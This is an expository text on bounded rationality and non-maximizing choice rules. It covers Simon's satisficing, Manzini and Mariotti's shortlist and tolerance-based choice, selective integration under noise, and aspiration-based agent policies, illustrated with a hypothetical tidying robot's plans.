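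## Bounded rationality: good-enough levels, ordered checks and limited computation

An agent with a safety threshold stops seeking safety once it reaches the threshold, but it still maximises the next objective. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) proposed a rule that sets a good-enough level for every objective and maximises none of them. He thought standard theory demands too much of decision-makers, who have to know what each option could lead to, value every result and rank all the results consistently. He saw no evidence that people do this in complex situations, so he looked for rules they could follow. Economists call this approach bounded rationality.

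### Levels that are good enough

Simon lets the payoff of an option be a vector, because someone who compares jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no common unit for them. A payoff (V₁, …, Vₙ) is satisfactory if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i, where the kᵢ are the agent's aspiration levels. If an option could lead to several results, all of them have to be satisfactory. In this procedure, called satisficing, the agent examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one.

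Here is how the workshop plans A = (3,2,1), B = (2,1,3) and C = (1,3,2) do with two sets of levels for task value, resource saving and low impact:

| Levels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1,1) | Passes | Passes | Fails on task value |
| (2,2,2) | Fails on low impact | Fails on resource saving | Fails on task value |

With the levels (2,1,1), the result depends on the order of the search. A robot that examines the plans in the order A, B, C takes A, and one that starts from C takes B. The robot can even take a dominated plan. If it examines A before A+ = (3,2,2), which dominates A, it takes A and never examines A+.

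In return, the robot needs much less computation. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but he had to examine fewer than 100.

With the levels (2,2,2), no plan passes. Simon describes two responses: the agent's levels can fall when satisfactory options are hard to find (and rise when they are easy to find), or the agent can look for more options, which Simon associates with persistence. A persistent robot might discover A+, which meets all three levels. A less persistent one has to lower a level, and the plan depends on which level it lowers. A passes if the robot lowers the low-impact level to 1, B if it lowers the resource-saving level, and C if it lowers the task-value level. Simon's central argument is that people generally have no weights for comparing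 the components of a payoff. The robot doesn't need weights either, but it does need to know which objective to compromise on first, which is part of the information that weights would have provided.

Satisficing choices can be consistent. Suppose the levels stay at (2,1,1), the robot always searches in the order C, B, A, and it accepts an unsatisfactory plan only if there is nothing else. It then takes B whenever B is available, A if B is missing, and C only when C is alone. These choices fit a ranking of B above A and A above C. The robot's choices also fit a ranking if it lowers its levels on a fixed schedule, because each plan can be ranked by the step at which it first passes. Inconsistent choices appear when the search order or the levels change between choices. Simon's levels do change, since they depend on how earlier searches went.

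Risk causes more trouble because the robot's preferences then violate Independence. Under the levels (2,1,1), A is satisfactory and C is not, so the robot prefers A. If each plan is mixed half and half with C, both lotteries can lead to C, so neither is satisfactory and the robot has no preference between them. The other three axioms hold. Continuity holds trivially because, with only two grades, the middle lottery is always as good as the best or the worst. A designer can restore Independence by ranking lotteries by their probability of a satisfactory result, which is ordinary expected utility with a utility of 1 for satisfactory results and 0 for all others.

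Accepting the first offer that reaches a good-enough level can also be the best policy for an agent that maximises. Simon's example is someone selling a house, who must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be £200,000, £250,000 or £300,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. On the third day the seller accepts any offer, which gives £250,000 on average, so on the second day the lowest acceptable price is £250,000. A seller who refuses the first offer can therefore expect (250,000 + 250,000 + 300,000)/3, or about £267,000, so on the first day the seller should accept only £300,000. In general, the lowest price worth accepting is the average the seller can expect after refusing. Calculating it requires the probabilities of all future offers. A seller without them, Simon suggests, will start with a high price and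 adjust it as offers come in.

### Shortlists and what they rule out

The tolerance rule and the rule of slack both apply criteria in a fixed order. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), Manzini and Mariotti turn this idea into a general theory of choice from menus. The agent has two criteria, each of which determines a winner for some pairs of options. The agent first removes every option that another option on the menu beats on the first criterion. The remaining options form a shortlist, from which the agent removes every option that another shortlisted option beats on the second criterion. Exactly one option must remain.

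In one example, an arbitrator chooses among allocations x, y and z, applying Pareto dominance first and fairness second. Allocation z dominates x, while fairness ranks x first, y second and z third. From the full menu the arbitrator picks y, because dominance eliminates x and fairness then eliminates z. From pairs, the arbitrator picks x over y and y over z on fairness, but z over x on dominance. These pairwise choices form a cycle, although each step of the procedure is easy to defend.

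If the theory allows cycles, one might suspect that it allows everything. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices fit some pair of criteria if and only if they meet two conditions:

- Expansion: an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two menus combined.
- Weak WARP: if someone chooses x over y when only these two are available, and also chooses x from a larger menu that contains y, then they don't choose y from any menu in between.

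WARP is the weak axiom of revealed preference, Paul Samuelson's condition that someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. The weaker version lets extra options change the choice, but limits how. For example, someone who picks steak over fish, and still picks steak when the menu also has many pizzas, can't switch to fish when it has only a few of those pizzas.

A shortlist obeys Weak WARP because x beats y by either the first criterion or the second. If x beats y by the first, it removes y from every menu that contains both. Suppose instead that x beats y by the second. Since x is chosen from the larger menu, nothing on that menu removes x in the first round. The same is then true of any smaller menu drawn from it, so x reaches the second round and removes y if y is still there.

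Expansion rules out a pattern that Manzini and Mariotti illustrate with a commuter who can take a bridge, a tunnel or a ring road. The commuter takes the bridge whenever only one other route is open, but takes the tunnel when all three are open. Checking two criteria in a fixed order, such as traffic and then length, cannot produce these choices. Neither of the other routes beats the bridge on traffic, because otherwise the commuter would not have taken the bridge against it. Any other route that survives the traffic check must lose to the bridge on length, so the commuter would take the bridge when all three are open. The same reasoning applies to any number of criteria checked in a fixed order.

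Even with three options, someone who chose at random would fail the test half the time. For a given choice from the full menu, there are eight possible combinations of choices from the three pairs. Two fit an ordinary ranking, two form a cycle that a shortlist can explain, and the other four have the commuter's pattern, which fails the test. The test assumes one definite choice from each menu, so experiments with people would need repeated choices and a statistical version of the test.

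### Checks with a neutral grade

In *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (2009), Manzini and Mariotti extend the tolerance rule to menus of any size and any number of criteria. Let fᵢ(s) be the score of option s on criterion i, and let σ be the tolerance. Starting from the whole menu S, the agent forms a series of survivor sets:

M₀(S) = S,

Mᵢ(S) = all s in Mᵢ₋₁(S) with fᵢ(s) + σ ≥ fᵢ(s′) for every s′ in Mᵢ₋₁(S).

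The agent applies its criteria in order. At each step it drops every option that falls short of the best remaining one by more than that criterion's tolerance, and it stops when one option is left. The rule of slack is the case with two criteria and a tolerance of zero on the second.

Each check can be very crude. Suppose the robot grades a score of 3 as good, 2 as neutral and 1 as bad. It removes a bad plan if a good one is available, but it doesn't remove a neutral plan or use one to remove others.

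| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low impact | Bad | Good | Neutral |
| 2. Task value | Good | Neutral | Bad |
| 3. Resource saving | Neutral | Bad | Good |

When the robot chooses between A and B, the first check removes A. Between A and C, the first check removes nothing and the second removes C. Between B and C, the first two checks remove nothing and the third removes B. The robot therefore chooses B over A, A over C and C over B. From the full menu it chooses C, because the first check removes A and the third removes B.

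Manzini and Mariotti characterise such choices by a condition called Reducibility. It applies to every collection of menus in which at least one menu offers a real choice. There must be two options, x and y, that appear together on at least one of these menus, such that deleting y from any menu in the collection that also contains x never changes the choice. In their example, a diner ignores steak tartare at any restaurant that serves pizza, whether or not the diner orders the pizza, because pizza is a bad sign about the kitchen. In the robot's case, B makes A irrelevant because deleting A changes neither the choice of B from A and B nor the choice of C from all three. The commuter's choices fail the condition because deleting any of the routes changes at least one choice.

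For finite menus drawn from a finite or countable set of options, choices come from a series of checks with tolerances if and only if they satisfy Reducibility, and three grades are always enough. With only two grades, pass and fail, the cycle disappears. Manzini and Mariotti report from earlier work with Michael Mandler that choosing by a checklist of properties is, on certain domains, equivalent to maximising a utility function. For example, the robot could check whether a plan scores at least 2 on low impact, then on task value, then on resource saving, with passes worth 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 respectively. B then gets 0.75, C gets 0.625 and A gets 0.375. The checklist always leaves the plan with the highest total, because passing an earlier check is worth more than passing all the later ones.

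The neutral grade is thus what makes a cycle possible. It also keeps the robot from rejecting a plan over a small shortfall.

### When noise favours cyclic choices

Shortcuts save effort but make decisions somewhat worse. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) argue in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that a procedure that produces cyclic preferences can also be the more accurate one if the brain adds up information imperfectly.

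In their model, selective integration, a person compares two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each. Before adding a pair of values, the person multiplies the lower one by 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. With w = 0, the values stay the same. With w = 0.5, when plan A is compared with plan B, A's scores become 3, 2 and 0.5, for a total of 5.5, and B's become 1, 0.5 and 3, for a total of 4.5. B beats C and C beats A by the same totals, although each plan's original scores add up to 6.

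Whether this helps depends on where the noise enters. Early noise distorts the values before the person adds them, and late noise distorts the totals. Tsetsos and colleagues simulated choices between two options whose values came from normal distributions with different averages. With only early noise, w = 0 gave the most correct choices. Adding late noise raised the best w above zero, and more late noise raised it further. Increasing the early noise brought it back towards zero.

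A small calculation shows what the discounting gains and loses. Suppose late noise with a standard deviation of 4 distorts the difference between the totals, and w is either 0 or 0.5:

| Better option | Worse option | Gap with w = 0 | Correct | Gap with w = 0.5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5,2) | (4,4,3) | 1 | 60% | 4 | 84% |
| (4,4,6) | (5,5,1) | 3 | 77% | −0.5 | 45% |

In the first row, the better option is ahead on most attributes, so discounting the lower values widens its lead and makes the noise less likely to reverse it. In the second row, the better option is behind on most attributes, and discounting makes it look worse. If the values are independent draws from two distributions of the same shape, the better option will be ahead more often than not. With enough late noise, the gains from discounting in cases like the first row outweigh the losses in cases like the second.

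The experiments suggest that people do something like this. In one, 28 participants watched two streams of nine bars and were paid for picking the stream with the higher average. When the averages were equal but one stream was ahead in six of the nine pairs, they chose that stream 61% to 63% of the time. Counting wins would explain this preference, but not why accuracy was 23 percentage points higher when the better stream was the more variable one. Selective integration predicts such an effect. For example, with w = 0.5, values of 5 and 1 against 3 and 3 give totals of 5.5 and 4.5, whereas counting gives a tie.

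In a further experiment, 21 participants chose repeatedly among three job candidates, and 11 significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Only three failed the stricter triangle inequality, which Tsetsos and colleagues consider too conservative for their task. Tsetsos and colleagues also found that people with more late noise discounted lower values more. The later study *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* likewise found a positive correlation between w and the randomness of a person's choices.

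The word "optimal" in the title applies only to the values of w that the simulations compare, not to all possible ways of computing a choice. If the person could multiply every value by 4 before the late noise arrived, the gaps in the table would be 4 and 12, compared with 4 and −0.5 for w = 0.5, and there would be no cycle. The benefit of discounting therefore depends on a limit to how strongly the brain can represent values. The model assumes this limit, because it can weaken a value but not strengthen one.

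The task also has a correct answer, the option with the higher average, and an average is a weighted sum with fixed weights. An agent that could calculate it without noise would satisfy all four axioms. The cycles do no harm here because the options in them are equally good. The strategy leads to worse results when one option is slightly better but behind on most attributes, and participants did make more mistakes in those trials. So the argument is an excuse for cyclic choices, but not a reason to have cyclic preferences. A robot that can add its stored scores almost exactly has no reason, on this argument, to discount any of them.

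### Aiming at a target instead of a maximum

Simon's levels are minimums, so a plan that pushes every objective to its extreme would also pass. Some AI safety researchers worry about such extremes, because an agent that maximises a badly specified objective may cause harm that its designer never considered. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents that aim for a target range, which they call an aspiration and which can also have an upper limit. The quantities it refers to are not objectives in the usual sense, since more of them need not be better.

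The simplest version has one quantity and a target average, say four items put away. If the robot knows the policies with the lowest and highest averages, it can choose between them at random at the start. If those averages are 0 and 6, picking the higher one with probability 2/3 gives an average of exactly 4, but the robot always follows one of the two extreme policies. A heating system using this method could average 20 degrees by choosing between 0 and 40.

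A better algorithm adjusts the target as the robot goes along. For every state s, let V̲(s) and V̄(s) be the lowest and highest average totals the robot can still achieve from there. Let Q̲(s,a) and Q̄(s,a) be the same for taking action a in that state. In state s with target e, the robot proceeds as follows:

1. It picks any action a. If e lies between Q̲(s,a) and Q̄(s,a), it keeps e as the target for that action.
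2. If not, it gives a the nearest achievable target, eₐ, and picks a second action b with a target e_b on the other side of e. It takes a with the probability p for which p·eₐ + (1−p)·e_b = e, and b otherwise.
3. It works out how far up the achievable range the chosen action's target lies: λ = (eₐ − Q̲(s,a)) / (Q̄(s,a) − Q̲(s,a)). (If the range is a single point, any λ will do.)
4. It acts, sees the new state s′, and sets its new target at the same relative height, V̲(s′) + λ(V̄(s′) − V̲(s′)).

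For example, suppose a side cupboard is open half the time. If it is open, the robot can put away any number of items from 4 to 10, and if it is closed, none. The achievable averages run from 2 to 5, so a target of 4 has λ = 2/3. If the robot finds the cupboard open, its new target is 4 + (2/3)·6 = 8, and if it finds the cupboard closed, its new target is 0. These average to 4, the original target. The method works in general because the lowest average for an action is whatever the action yields immediately plus the average of the lowest values over the states it can lead to, and the same holds for the highest. Targets set at the same relative height in each of those states therefore average out to the original target, once the immediate yield is added.

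The new target serves the same purpose as the allowance that the robot in the corridor had to carry forward to stay within an average limit. The robot has to store the new target because the state alone doesn't show how much the robot still has to do.

With several quantities, the target becomes a region. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most €1 each. For d quantities, their algorithm finds d + 1 reference policies whose average results surround a point in the region. With task value and cost, the reference policies could be doing nothing (0,0), the small job (4,4) and the large job (10,6), which form a triangle. The robot can achieve any point inside the triangle on average by choosing among the three at random, with probabilities of 12.5%, 62.5% and 25% for (5,4). At each step, the full algorithm shifts the target region, and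 shrinks it where necessary, so that it stays achievable.

Usually, many policies hit the same target, so the designer can choose among them for safety. Dima and colleagues suggest, for example, avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against strictly minimising any such measure and prefer some random choice among adequate actions, because they think a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. A theorem guarantees that the agent hits its target, but it assumes a correct model of an environment with finitely many states, none of which can recur. The safety benefits are still a proposal. The guarantee also covers only the average. For example, the robot at the side cupboard never puts away four items.

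### Could a utility function do the same?

An aspiration sorts policies into those that hit the target and those that miss, but doesn't rank policies within either group. If we treat policies in the same group as incomparable, the agent violates Completeness. If we treat them as equally good, Completeness and Transitivity hold, and so does Continuity, for the same trivial reason as with Simon's two grades, but Independence fails. Suppose the target is an average of 3 to 5 items. Putting away 0 for certain and putting away 8 for certain both miss, so they are equally good. If each is mixed half and half with a certain 8, the first mixture averages 4 and hits the target, while the second still gives 8 and misses.

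No utility function over totals can reproduce the distinction. Suppose the target is an average of exactly 4, and the robot can put away any number of items from 0 to 8. An even chance of 0 or 8 meets the target, so no policy could have a higher expected utility. But its expected utility is the average of the utilities of 0 and 8, which equals the maximum only if both utilities do. Putting away 0 for certain would then also have the highest expected utility, although it misses the target. A constant utility function fails too, because it gives every policy the same expected utility, including those that miss the target.

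A utility function can still match a particular piece of behaviour. For example, a function that peaks at 4 fits a robot that puts away exactly four items. But it ranks an even chance of 0 or 8 below a certain 4, whereas both satisfy the aspiration. If the designer wants each total, not just the average, to fall between 3 and 5, a utility of 1 inside that range and 0 outside expresses the goal exactly. The agent then maximises its probability of landing in the range, and all four axioms hold. But it is also a maximiser again, and would do anything it could to raise that probability from 99% to 99.9%. Setting an aspiration of, say, 95% to 97% for the probability can avoid this, but that is again a target for an average and violates Independence.
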